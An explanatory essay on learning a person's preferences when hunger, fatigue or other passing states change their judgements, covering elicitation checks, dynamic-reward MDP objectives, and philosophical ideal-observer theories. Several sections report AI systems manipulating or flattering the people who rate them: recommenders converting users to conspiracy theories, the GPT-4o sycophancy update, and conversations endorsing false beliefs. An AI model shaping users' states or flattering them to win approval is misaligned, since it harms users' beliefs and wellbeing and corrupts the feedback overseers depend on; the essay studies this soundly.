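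The calculation assumes that the shifts are independent and average out to zero. This assumption fails if the assistant always asks just before lunch, so it should vary the time of day. Even then, the low variance only means that it has a precise estimate of Ana's average rating across her states, which may not be what it needs. If she is hungry in half of the sessions, the salad averages 6.0 and the burger 6.6. An assistant that relied on these averages would order the burger even for days when she will already have eaten and would prefer the salad.

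### Repeating and rewording questions

Spreading questions out is worth the trouble only if Ana's state changes her answers, which the assistant can check by repeating some questions. Suppose again that she is hungry in half of the sessions, and picks the salad 62% of the time after eating and 15% when hungry. Two answers to the same question will match 64% of the time if they come from the same session, but only 53% if they come from different sessions. If her state had no effect, the two figures would be equal. The assistant would need about 150 repeats of each kind to bring the margin of error down to the size of this gap, though it could pool repeats of many different questions. It should also space out the repeats within a session, because Ana may give the same answer just because she remembers it.

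A repeat rate without this comparison is harder to interpret. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own past queries, where only one answer in each pair used personal facts about them. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Even someone who makes her usual choice 80% of the time would repeat her first choice only 68% of the time. People chose an answer again 74% of the time if they had first called it "much better", compared with 59% for "slightly better". We would expect a difference in this direction, but with so few comparisons its 95% interval runs from about −7 to 37 percentage points.

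Ghafouri and colleagues recommend four checks, each for a different problem. The last column of the table is about whether each check would also reveal a passing state.

| Check | Problem it is meant to detect | Passing states it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a question in a later session | The person has no real preference | Any that differ between the sessions |
| Ask the same thing in different words | The person constructs a preference from the wording | None, if both versions come in one session |
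| Vary the order of the options at random | The person takes the easiest acceptable answer | Tiredness, if it makes people pick the first option |
| Ask several questions about one quality and compare groups of people | People understand a word such as "helpful" differently | Probably none |

The first two checks work best separately. If the assistant rewords a question and also asks it on another day, a change in Ana's answer could come from either the wording or her state.

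Consistent answers don't necessarily come from the right state. Ana would answer repeated questions consistently if the assistant always asked at noon. Two of her answers match 75% of the time when she is hungry, compared with 53% after she has eaten, because the burger wins by a larger margin when she is hungry. An engineer who kept only her most consistent answers would mostly keep those she gave while hungry.

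### Letting people say they have no preference

People who are forced to choose give an answer even when they have no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which the pattern of answers changed dramatically once people could reply "I don't know". Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* could say that two answers were "about the same", and did so in 148 of 821 judgements (18%).

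Offering an "about the same" option takes almost no effort and should remove some meaningless answers, but it doesn't remove the effect of hunger. When Ana is hungry, she clearly prefers the burger and will say so. She is more likely to answer "about the same" after eating, when she values the two meals almost equally. Suppose the assistant asks half of its questions in each state and discards her "about the same" replies, which she gives to half of the questions she gets after eating. Two-thirds of the remaining answers will then come from when she was hungry, instead of half. The assistant can avoid this by counting each "about the same" as half a choice for each meal.

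Discarding weak preferences has the same drawback on a larger scale. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used only the 291 "much better" judgements to train and test its model, because the "slightly better" answers were less stable. This is reasonable if weak answers are mostly noise, but if a passing state makes people feel more strongly, the filter will favour judgements they made in that state.

### Recording the state and choosing who answers

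The assistant could begin each session by asking Ana how hungry, tired and cheerful she is. This takes a few seconds and makes it possible to compute a separate reward function for each state. But the questions might affect her later judgements, as mentioning the weather seemed to affect people's answers in the telephone experiment on life satisfaction. Recording when she last ate, or how long she has been working, draws less attention to how she feels.

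*Improving annotator selection in Active Learning*, a master's dissertation, uses annotators' mood and fatigue to decide who should label each item. It suggests that employers could eventually measure these states from workers' pupils and heartbeats, which would be intrusive for learning someone's everyday preferences.

The dissertation compared a program that used only raters' past accuracy with one that also used their mood and fatigue. The second program obtained 36.8% more correct labels when each step of fatigue lowered a rater's accuracy by 2%, and 42.3% more when each step lowered it by 4%. The models trained on these labels improved much less, by 2.5% and 3.7%.

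But all the raters were simulated. The dissertation assumes that each extra point of mood on a ten-point scale raises accuracy by 6%, a figure adapted from research on productivity at other tasks. It reports finding no measurements of how much fatigue matters, so the simulation uses two guesses. The program predicted errors with the same rules that the simulation used to produce them. The results therefore show how much an employer would gain if the assumptions were right. The dissertation calls for tests with real people.

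The simulated raters labelled things like handwritten digits, which have correct answers. Ana's choice of lunch has no correct answer to check against, and nobody else can answer for her. Her assistant could only wait until she was rested and cheerful before asking, which assumes that her judgements in that state are the ones to follow.

### Changing the display, the training or the wording

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues reused the delivery game in which a van earns money by reaching its destination. They tried to get people to compare clips by one of two rules, preferring either the clip with the higher total reward or the one with the lower regret.

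In the first experiment, 124 people compared pairs of clips. Some saw each clip's total reward, some saw its regret, and a control group saw neither. Nobody told them to use the numbers. This display wouldn't work in practice because it requires the reward function that the researchers are trying to learn.

The second experiment had ten people per group. The researchers taught participants to calculate one of the quantities, gave them practice pairs with feedback, and then asked them directly which path scored higher on it. A follow-up trained new participants in the same way but tested them on a different game, which was about a spaceship.

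The last experiment changed only the question, with nine people per group. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?" Another group was asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage the total-reward rule, and a third was asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage the regret rule. The table shows how often people's choices matched each rule.

| What the researchers changed | Rule | Control group | Changed group |
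|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Total reward | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Display | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Total reward | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Total reward | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Wording | Total reward | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Wording | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

A few words on the screen shifted about one choice in ten towards the total-reward rule. The regret wording had no clear effect, perhaps because people already judged mostly by regret. In a version of the game with tunnels that moved the van to random places, a question designed to encourage a third rule significantly moved people towards regret instead.

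Training had larger effects but took about twice as long. People who learned the regret rule and then a new game found it harder to focus than those who learned the total-reward rule, and the researchers suspect that fatigue is why the regret training didn't carry over. If so, training meant to make people's answers more consistent can also tire them in a way that affects their answers. But the fatigue can't have been severe, because these participants rated the difficulty of focusing at only 2.4 out of 7.

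These results are less certain than they look because the groups were small. The statistical tests treat choices as independent, but in the experiments after the first, each group's choices all came from nine or ten people. The researchers also removed 19 of 49 people from the main training experiment and 33 of 60 from the wording experiment for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention.

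### Better measurement, or new preferences?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they want to change how people express their reward function without changing the function itself. They could check the outcome in the delivery game because everyone had learned the same rewards. Reward functions computed from the influenced answers usually led to better driving than those computed from the control group's answers.

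In one exception, people trained in the total-reward rule gave answers that matched it far more often, but the van drove worse. The researchers attribute this to the problem with equally long clips described earlier, since too few of the random clips ended at the destination. Adding 50 artificial answers about clips that did end there improved the driving. Getting people to follow a rule helps only if the rule and the questions together contain the information the program needs.

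Participants in the main training experiment rated their agreement with the regret rule at 6.3 and with the total-reward rule at 4.2, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). Regret training may therefore have helped people apply a standard they already held. People trained in total reward were partly answering by someone else's standard, which a program would have recorded as their own preference.

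In ordinary life there is no list of true rewards to check answers against. If the assistant asked Ana "Which meal tastes better?", her answers would probably be steadier than if it asked which she preferred, since she would no longer have to weigh taste against health. It would then have a good measure of taste but no information about how much she cares about health. Asking which lunch she would be glad, at three o'clock, to have eaten would push her towards health instead. Such wording can reduce the influence of hunger, but only because the designer has already decided what Ana should consider.

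### Asking people to imagine another state

The assistant could ask Ana one extra hypothetical question instead of waiting until she has eaten: "If you weren't hungry, which lunch would you want tomorrow?" Stuart Armstrong, co-author of the proof that behaviour alone can't reveal what people want, discusses hypothetical questions more generally in *One-step hypothetical preferences*. He points out that people have few of their preferences in mind at any moment and need a prompt to bring up the rest. A friend's question or an email can make them picture a situation and judge it. A "one-step hypothetical" is a prompt about something they have never considered, such as whether Neanderthals should have human rights if a living tribe were found.

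Armstrong wants the prompts to be short, and considers only how the person would react to each one if it were the first in a period such as a week, because otherwise the questioning might change the person's values. Nobody could test every possible question this way, so an AI system would have to estimate the reactions.

Armstrong expects the answers to depend on phrasing and timing, and to contradict each other more often when the question is unfamiliar. A commenter asked whether such questions reveal hidden preferences or force choices that might have gone differently in other circumstances. Armstrong replied that they do a bit of both, but that the pattern of contradictions is informative. If the system estimated Ana's reactions at every hour of the week, it would find that she wants the burger at noon and the salad at two, but it would still need to resolve that conflict.

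Armstrong's post is a proposal and reports no experiment. The evidence on projection bias suggests that imagining another state only partly works, so a hungry Ana who tried to judge as if she had eaten might still put the burger first.

### Asking for the values behind an answer

People rarely explain their choices, and when they do, their explanations often have little to do with values. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) used a language model to classify the reasons that participants in the PRISM dataset gave for preferring one chatbot answer to another. Participants said that the answer fitted their values in only 11.4% of their comments. They may have left out values that did influence them, but a program given only their choices has even less information about their reasons.

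Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to elicit people's values directly. They define a value as a set of things that someone pays attention to when choosing, and count only things that matter to the person for their own sake. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might check that it is open and that it suits an intimate conversation, but only the second check reflects a value.

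GPT-4 interviewed 500 Americans about how a chatbot should respond to a difficult request, such as a Christian girl asking what to do about a possible abortion. If someone replied with a slogan, GPT-4 could ask what had mattered in a real choice they had made, or ask about a person they admired. It then summarised the value on a card, which the participant could edit. The process typically took 15 minutes. Of the participants, 97% arrived at a card and 89.1% felt well represented by the process.

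These cards are more specific than single words. Klingefjord and colleagues show three different cards that could all be called honesty, including one about admitting uncertainty and one about being true to oneself. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) also found, in open-ended answers, that people who all valued truthfulness had conflicting ideas of what it meant.

Asking about past choices might also make the answers depend less on the person's present state, since it brings in decisions from other days. The experiment didn't test this, because participants weren't interviewed again in a different state. The 89.1% also doesn't show that the cards were accurate. *AI and My Values* (2026), a study of what people think when an AI infers their values from casual conversations, warns that a persuasive explanation can win people over even if it is wrong. Klingefjord and colleagues had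 a related worry about a later stage, in which participants read GPT-4's stories about people moving from one value to another and judged whether those people had become wiser. They also had not yet trained a model on the results, so they couldn't say whether people would prefer using one.

Asking Ana for reasons helps mainly because they can distinguish changes that look the same in her choices. If she mentions only taste, she may have overlooked health, and a reminder would settle whether she had. If she says she knows about health but doesn't care about it today, hunger may have changed her weights. Her explanation could still be wrong, and she gives it while she is hungry. The hour-long interviews described earlier also did little to predict how people would resolve hard dilemmas, so the assistant should use her reasons to interpret her choices, not to replace them.

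## What should a system optimise when a person's judgements differ between states?

Suppose Ana's assistant has learned an accurate reward function for each of her states by questioning her. When she has eaten, the salad is worth 6.5 to her and the burger 6.0. When she is hungry, they are worth 5.5 and 7.2. The assistant still has to decide which function to use when it orders.

The decision gets harder if the assistant can change her state. Say it can bring her a snack at eleven. With the snack, she isn't hungry at lunch, and the best meal is a salad worth 6.5. Without it, she is hungry, and the best meal is the burger, worth 7.2. An assistant built to maximise how much she enjoys each lunch at the time will withhold the snack because she gives higher scores when hungry, unless the snack itself is worth more than 0.7.

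### Reward functions that the system can change

Carroll and colleagues describe such situations with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It keeps the states and actions of an ordinary MDP and adds a set Θ of cognitive states, each with its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′). The transition function now covers the person as well as the world:

T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t).

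This is the probability that the world moves to s_{t+1} and the person to θ_{t+1} when the system takes action a_t. For example, bringing the snack puts a plate on Ana's desk and moves her from hungry to fed.

Any of the reward functions can score any step, even one where the person is in a different state. This matters because people have opinions about what should happen to them in other states. After a meal, for example, Ana may well think she should eat salad even when she is hungry.

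A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it has the highest expected total reward when R_θ scores every step. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state the person could reach. Ana's lunches are ambiguous because she prefers the salad in one state and the burger in the other. If she preferred the salad in both, they would be unambiguous even though the reward values differed between states.

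### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist by the next step; otherwise, he returns to his ordinary self.

| Who is judging | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

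Bob currently wants the system never to show him this material, even if he came to believe it. If he became a conspiracy theorist, he would want the system to always show it to him. No policy is best by both standards, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

Now suppose the system's score is the sum of Bob's judgements at each moment. The first exposure subtracts 100, because he is still his ordinary self when it happens, and every later one adds 100.

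| Number of steps | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

If the system plans three or more steps ahead, it converts Bob. A stronger initial objection only means it has to plan further ahead: if the first exposure lowered the reward by 10,000 instead of 100, the system would still convert him if it planned at least 113 steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for simple cases with two reward functions, predictable outcomes and a change that can't be undone. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

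Adding the two Bobs' numbers assumes that 100 points from one mean the same as 100 points from the other, which philosophers and economists dispute. Someone might still reply that if the numbers are right, Bob is better off converted, and that if he isn't, his present self should have reported a larger loss. Carroll and colleagues answer that the converted Bob could then raise his numbers too, and the two would go on outbidding each other.

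This second point is a practical problem for Ana's assistant, because choices between pairs of meals reveal only differences in reward within a state. They can show that she prefers the burger by 1.7 when hungry, but not that a burger eaten hungry is worth more than a salad eaten after a snack. An assistant that had learned only from such comparisons would have no good grounds for withholding the snack, though its reward model might still assign a higher reward to withholding it.

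### Judging by the present, the start or the end

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ in whose judgement counts. They test the objectives on Bob and several other invented people, including Derek, whose case they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he isn't pursuing it. His AI assistant could push him into becoming one, but he would then hate the life.

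| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Pushes him |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts him | Pushes him until the last step |
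| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes him |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Privileged reward | One chosen state | Depends on the state | Depends on the state |
| ParetoUD | Every state the person could reach | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

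Real-time reward seems respectful because the person judges each moment while living through it. It is roughly what a recommender system maximises when it counts clicks over a long period, and what TAMER learns from a trainer's key presses. Bob's case shows its main failure, but it can also lead a system to do something the person opposes in every state. Suppose someone in an ordinary state gives 5 for being left alone and 0 for being influenced, and in an altered state gives 25 and 20. They prefer to be left alone in both states. Over three steps, leaving them alone gives a total of 15, but influencing them twice and then stopping gives 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because the first influence puts them in the altered state.

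A myopic system considers only the next step, so it has no incentive to change a person for the sake of later reward. It may still influence people if doing so raises its immediate reward. Clickbait, for example, earns a click but later leaves the reader disillusioned with the recommendations. A system with a longer horizon will take that later effect into account, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a longer horizon also allows slower strategies, such as encouraging addictive use. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

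It can be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose one video at a time, but it based each choice on a prediction of how long the user would keep watching in that session. Carroll and colleagues argue that if engineers repeatedly retrain such a system on the results of its own choices, and its predictions are good enough, it will eventually behave like one that plans ahead.

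Initial reward uses the judgements the person gave when the system learned their reward function. The system may still change the person, even though later changes in their judgements don't affect its score. Initial reward works for Bob as he is now. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his rewards, it will keep him one, and will pull him back if he recovers. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Retraining may not help, because by then he will ask for more of the same. In Derek's case, the system pursues his original ambition, which turns him into someone who rates his life at −10 at every step. An assistant that learned Ana's tastes shortly before lunch may order burgers from then on, even for days when she will already have eaten.

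Under final reward, the person judges everything in hindsight. People often understand their wants better afterwards, but the system may have changed the person who is judging. It can convert Bob in one step. If the system does nothing, Bob ends the step with his views unchanged and gives it 10, but if it shows him a conspiracy theory, he ends the step as a believer and gives it 100.

Carroll and colleagues think ordinary RLHF resembles final reward if each word of a chatbot's answer counts as a step, because raters judge the answer after reading all of it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. If the whole answer counts as one step, RLHF looks myopic instead. A system trained over whole conversations, with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after each reply, would then maximise something like real-time reward. These comparisons are loose because they depend on simplifying assumptions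 about who gives the feedback and what the system can tell about that person's state.

### Avoiding influence

Natural shifts reward scores each step by the states the person would have passed through if the system had done nothing. This avoids locking Bob in, because he can still change his mind by himself. It doesn't protect Derek, who would have stayed ambitious if left alone, so the system still pushes him towards poetry. It also doesn't reward the system for helping people change for the better in ways they wouldn't have managed alone.

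The constrained version goes further and forbids any policy that alters how the person's states develop. It handles both men well, but in most of the examples the only policy it allows is to do nothing. Taken literally, it would stop Ana's assistant from bringing her a snack she wouldn't otherwise have eaten, because the snack would end her hunger.

Both objectives need a definition of "doing nothing", which isn't always obvious. A social media feed, for example, has to show posts in some order. Researchers have compared feeds with a chronological list, with random recommendations and with no platform at all, and the estimate of the feed's influence differs with each baseline.

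Privileged reward means choosing one state and using its judgements throughout. The state could be Bob's present one, or that of an imaginary observer who is calm and fully informed. Carroll and colleagues accept this if the chosen reward function leads to good behaviour, but somebody has to choose it. Derek's case raises a further difficulty, because following his ambitious self's judgement turns him into somebody else, even if that self is the right judge.

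The last objective, ParetoUD, uses the person's judgements in every state. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing in each reachable state. Among these policies, the system picks one for which no alternative would be rated higher in one state without being rated lower in another. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed a similar test for nudges, under which people should approve of a nudge both before and after it. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Which career Taylor would rate higher depends on the one chosen, but Taylor would rate staying stuck as worst in every state, so the system may encourage either career.

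ParetoUD is cautious, and its results depend heavily on what would have happened anyway. If Ana would otherwise eat a stale sandwich worth 5 to her in either state, both the salad and the burger pass, and the rule doesn't rank them. But the burger can't replace a standing order for salad, because she rates it lower after eating, and the salad can't replace a standing order for a burger, because she rates it lower when hungry.

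Carroll and colleagues conclude that each objective either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be very useful. Their examples are tiny and invented, so they prove that each objective can fail but not how often it would. The analysis also assumes that the designer knows every reward function and how the person moves between states. Real designers would face the same choice knowing much less. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people generally find acceptable ways to help others whose wants change, even without a theory of what is optimal.

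### Why a bigger reward function doesn't settle it

An engineer might object that one reward function is enough if it takes the person's state as an input. Ana's two functions would become one that gives the burger 7.2 when the input is "hungry" and 6.0 when it is "fed".

Most people would take this to mean that the assistant should look up her state at each moment and use the matching number. That objective is real-time reward, under which the system converts Bob and withholds Ana's snack. The engineer has chosen it from the eight objectives without noticing, and it is still not fully specified. Bob's state changes during the step in which the system converts him, so the reward for that step could be −100 or 100, depending on which state is used as the input.

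The engineer could instead leave open which state to look up. The single function would then just be a more compact way to write the two old ones, and the engineer would still have to decide which to use.

Carroll and colleagues also prove that for any objective in a DR-MDP, there is an ordinary MDP with the same optimal policies. The construction stores the whole history in the state and gives no reward until the end, when the reward equals the value the objective assigns to that history. A single reward function can therefore express any objective, but someone must first choose the objective.

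### Diana and her trainer

Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which will leave her energised, or leave her alone. While she is tired, she rates being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. Once energised, she rates a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she thinks the trainer should nudge her even when she is tired.

Diana's case has the same numbers, states, actions and transitions as Bob's, so any objective that converts Bob also nudges Diana, and any objective that leaves him alone leaves her on the sofa. Many people would say that the trainer should nudge Diana but that the other system should leave Bob alone. If they are right, no objective that uses only the mathematical structure can give the right answer in both cases. Carroll and colleagues are less sure about Diana than about Bob. She may have good reason to want some peace,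 and a trainer that overrides her could be paternalistic.

The model seems to leave out what makes these two cases different, since Bob presumably ends up with false beliefs and Diana doesn't. Carroll and colleagues accept that their result depends partly on such omissions, but they doubt that designers could identify everything relevant and get people to express it as rewards. Adding the missing differences also wouldn't remove the main problem, because someone would still have to decide that false beliefs count against a change and that a faster heartbeat doesn't.

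Diana's case is closer than Bob's to the subject of passing states, because both her tiredness and her energy will wear off. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that we can't tell from behaviour whether hunger changes what Ana wants or makes her choose badly. Diana's case adds a further problem, because even with a complete and accurate list of what she wants in each state, the trainer still wouldn't know what to do.

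### When ratings reward flattery

A chatbot can change the state of the person who rates it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that had done well in user tests. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to reverse the update three days after completing the release.

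OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early explanation. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and it acknowledges that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI followed the users' response and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The update also changed other things, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, so the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

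It also doesn't show that the model changed anyone's state, because people may simply enjoy agreement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model that either took their side or didn't. People whose model took their side rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and trusted it more. In a second experiment, 804 people read invented conflicts, and the effects on their judgements were larger.

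So the same conversation changed people's view of the conflict and led them to rate the model higher. The experiments compare two models, so part of the gap may come from the less agreeable one making people doubt themselves. They also don't show that people rated the flattering model higher because their view had changed, or that the new view lasted.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could lead users to false beliefs, to value judgements that weren't really their own, or to actions that conflicted with their values. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk received more approval than average.

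Some users sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". For these people, real-time and final reward would differ for the same conversation. Others adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed and acted on them, so Bob's case resembles real ones. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the risk of harm rather than harm itself, and people who rate conversations may not be typical users. The researchers also note that some people may really want to defer to an AI. They define harm in terms of a person's deeper values, which comes close to choosing a privileged state.

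OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This should help when people come to regret what they first enjoyed, as with clickbait, but it won't help when the system has changed what satisfies them. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. If the assistant is trained to maximise her later satisfaction, soothing her worries about her health might work better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then be content, so her ratings would never reveal a problem.

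### Governing how preferences form

*Constructive Alignment*, the 2026 proposal that models a person's preferences and beliefs separately, starts from the view that AI systems can't avoid shaping what people want. It criticises ParetoUD for recommending inaction too readily, which is fair in Bob's case, though ParetoUD does recommend action in Taylor's. It proposes instead that a system should maximise its best estimate of a person's well-being over time, within limits on how it may change that person. The table lists the five limits and how they would probably apply to Bob and Diana.

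| Limit | What it requires | Stops Bob's conversion? | Stops Diana's nudge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Short-term wants, goals, identity and values don't conflict too much | Perhaps | Probably not |
| Reflective endorsement | The person isn't too dissatisfied at the end | No | No |
| Bounded influence | Preferences don't move too far or too fast from a baseline | Yes, if the limit is tight | Yes, if the limit is tight |
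| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that shape preferences don't grow | Yes, if the theories are false | No |
| Empowerment | The person keeps their options open when the system is unsure what they want | Perhaps | Probably not |

Epistemic integrity separates the two cases most clearly, because it uses information that the reward functions lack. Bounded influence treats the cases alike unless the designer picks a different baseline for each. The paper allows this and suggests that an educational system might be compared with a human tutor, so Diana's trainer could perhaps be compared with a human trainer. The paper also concedes that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide when someone's existing preferences are harmful, as in addiction.

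The proposal is a sketch, with no experiments. It leaves open how to measure conflict between a person's preferences, how to measure the distance between two sets of preferences, and how strict each limit should be. *Constructive Alignment* says that these decisions involve value judgements as well as facts. The difficulties grow when people influence one another, a case the paper leaves to future work. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) addresses this case by studying how closely AI systems should follow a population's values while those values are changing.

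The limits give less guidance in Ana's case than in Bob's. Hunger doesn't give her any false beliefs about burgers, so epistemic integrity rules nothing out. Reflective endorsement depends on how satisfied she is at the end of a period whose length the designer chooses. She will judge her lunch on a full stomach if the period ends at two o'clock, but hungry if it ends at noon the next day.

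## Is there a state of mind whose judgements deserve priority?

Any time a designer picks for Ana to judge her lunch will favour one of her states of mind. This would be acceptable if she judged better in that state than in the others. Philosophers have looked for such a state to say what makes an action right or a life good. Economists have a more practical reason to want one, since they often measure welfare by people's choices, which can conflict.

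### A calm, informed observer

In 1952, the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that an action is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine everyone's experiences, and is impartial. Richard Brandt described a similar observer who is also calm and otherwise normal. According to Brandt, as quoted in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (Kawall, 2006), one merit of the theory is that it explains why people reject their earlier opinions when they think ignorance or self-interest produced them.

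An impartial observer can't tell Ana how much to care about taste, because that depends on her. To judge what is good for one person, philosophers use an ideal advisor, an improved version of that person. A LessWrong post co-written by crazy88 gives the example of someone who reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. A fully informed version of them would advise against drinking it. The advisor's own wants don't show what is good for the ordinary person, who may need to look up when a film starts, while an advisor who knows everything doesn't. Peter Railton therefore asked in 1986 what the advisor would want the ordinary person to want.

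David Sobel objected in 1994 that an advisor's views would also change over time, so Ana would have a different advisor for every moment, and these advisors could disagree. He also argued that we can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one can leave us unable to judge another fairly. The advisor would therefore have to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life may be very different from living it, and the process might drive the advisor mad. An advisor used to perfection might also decide that Ana would be better off dead.

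Connie Rosati doubts that such an advisor is possible. Norlin (1995), who reviewed her paper, explains the problem by comparing a choice of ice cream with a choice between a life of sympathy for others and a life of deliberate insensitivity. Eating liquorice ice cream doesn't change what you like, but living either of those lives would. An advisor who could fully appreciate both would have to be so changeable that no personality remained to prefer one. Rosati also asks why people should listen to the advisor, since someone without empathy, who freely tells friends their faults, may not care what a more empathetic self would recommend.

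Norlin replies that these objections apply only to advisors who know everything. We could instead ask what a person would want if she knew all that she is capable of knowing. Fumagalli's *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2025) argues for a similarly modest standard, under which preferences count if they rest on accurate information and are reasonably consistent. This seems right for lunch, since choosing between two meals doesn't require experience of every possible life. But both of Ana's states meet the standard, because she knows what is in a burger whether or not she is hungry, and her preferences are consistent within each state. Only the requirement of calm could distinguish the two states, and we would still need a reason to think that calm people are better judges of what to have for lunch.

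The post co-written by crazy88 suggests accepting that the advisors disagree. It adapts an idea from Nick Bostrom, in which a computer simulates many versions of the person, developed from different starting times, and lets them vote and trade with each other, so none of them has to live several lives and forget them. But the result depends on how the votes are divided. Suppose Ana is hungry for three of her sixteen waking hours. If votes are divided by time spent in each state, the versions of her that have eaten can outvote the hungry ones about every lunch, but if each state gets half of the votes, they tie.

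Some critics also doubt that we could know what an ideal observer would say. Kawall answers that we can predict how a bat will react without having echolocation, and that our predictions need only be reliable, not certain. His example is torture, which any informed observer would presumably condemn. The observer's view is much harder to predict when informed people disagree, as they might about the burger.

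### Preferences about preferences

Perhaps Ana herself should decide which of her wants to trust. People have preferences about their own preferences, or meta-preferences. For example, Ana may want a burger and wish that she didn't. Stuart Armstrong uses such wishes in a research agenda for constructing a person's reward function. He starts with partial preferences, which compare two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich or poor, within the person's own mental model of the world. The procedure would go roughly like this:

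1. Collect the person's partial preferences, partly by asking the one-step hypotheticals described earlier.
2. Give each one a weight for how strongly the person holds it, and reduce the weight if the situation is far-fetched.
3. Group similar preferences and extend them to new situations. A fear of being mugged might become a general aversion to violence and theft.
4. Sort the preferences into levels, so that each meta-preference concerns only the levels below it.
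5. Start at the top, use each level to raise or lower the weights in the level below, and add up the results.

Suppose Ana is hungry, with a weight of 0.7 on taste and 0.3 on health, but wishes she cared more about her health. If, for illustration, this wish multiplies the weight on health by 1.5, rescaling the weights to add up to 1 gives 0.61 for taste and 0.39 for health. The burger still scores higher than the salad, 6.7 to 6.0. If the wish doubles the weight on health instead, the rescaled weight on taste falls to 0.54 and the salad scores higher, 6.3 to 6.2. Armstrong wants the strength of these preferences to matter, so that a vague wish about one's wants doesn't override a strong want.

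The agenda avoids the proof that behaviour alone can't reveal what people want by looking for preferences in mental models. Armstrong accepts that this is an assumption he has chosen. He also says he is constructing a reward function, and doesn't claim to be discovering an existing one.

*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* warns that people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if an AI acted on them. If so, each extra level of meta-preferences could make the result worse. The post also compares the agenda to early image recognition, where researchers designed features by hand until large models that learned their own features did better. A commenter replied that an AI could work out several plausible ways to extend a person's answers, then ask the person about cases where these disagree. The post's author doubted that people could answer reliably,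 because their answers to unfamiliar questions are often contradictory and poorly thought out.

Another critic asked Armstrong how a program could extend a preference for positive experiences to every physical system, when nobody knows how to tell which systems have experiences. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning can't do this yet.

Neither problem matters much for lunch, where the difficulty is that Ana's state can also affect her meta-preferences. After a meal she may wish she cared more about her health, and when hungry she may wish she worried about it less. Adding more levels of preferences won't help if hunger affects those too. Armstrong considers averaging a person's preferences over time, but notes that a short period gives too much influence to momentary urges, while a long one leaves more room for drift and manipulation.

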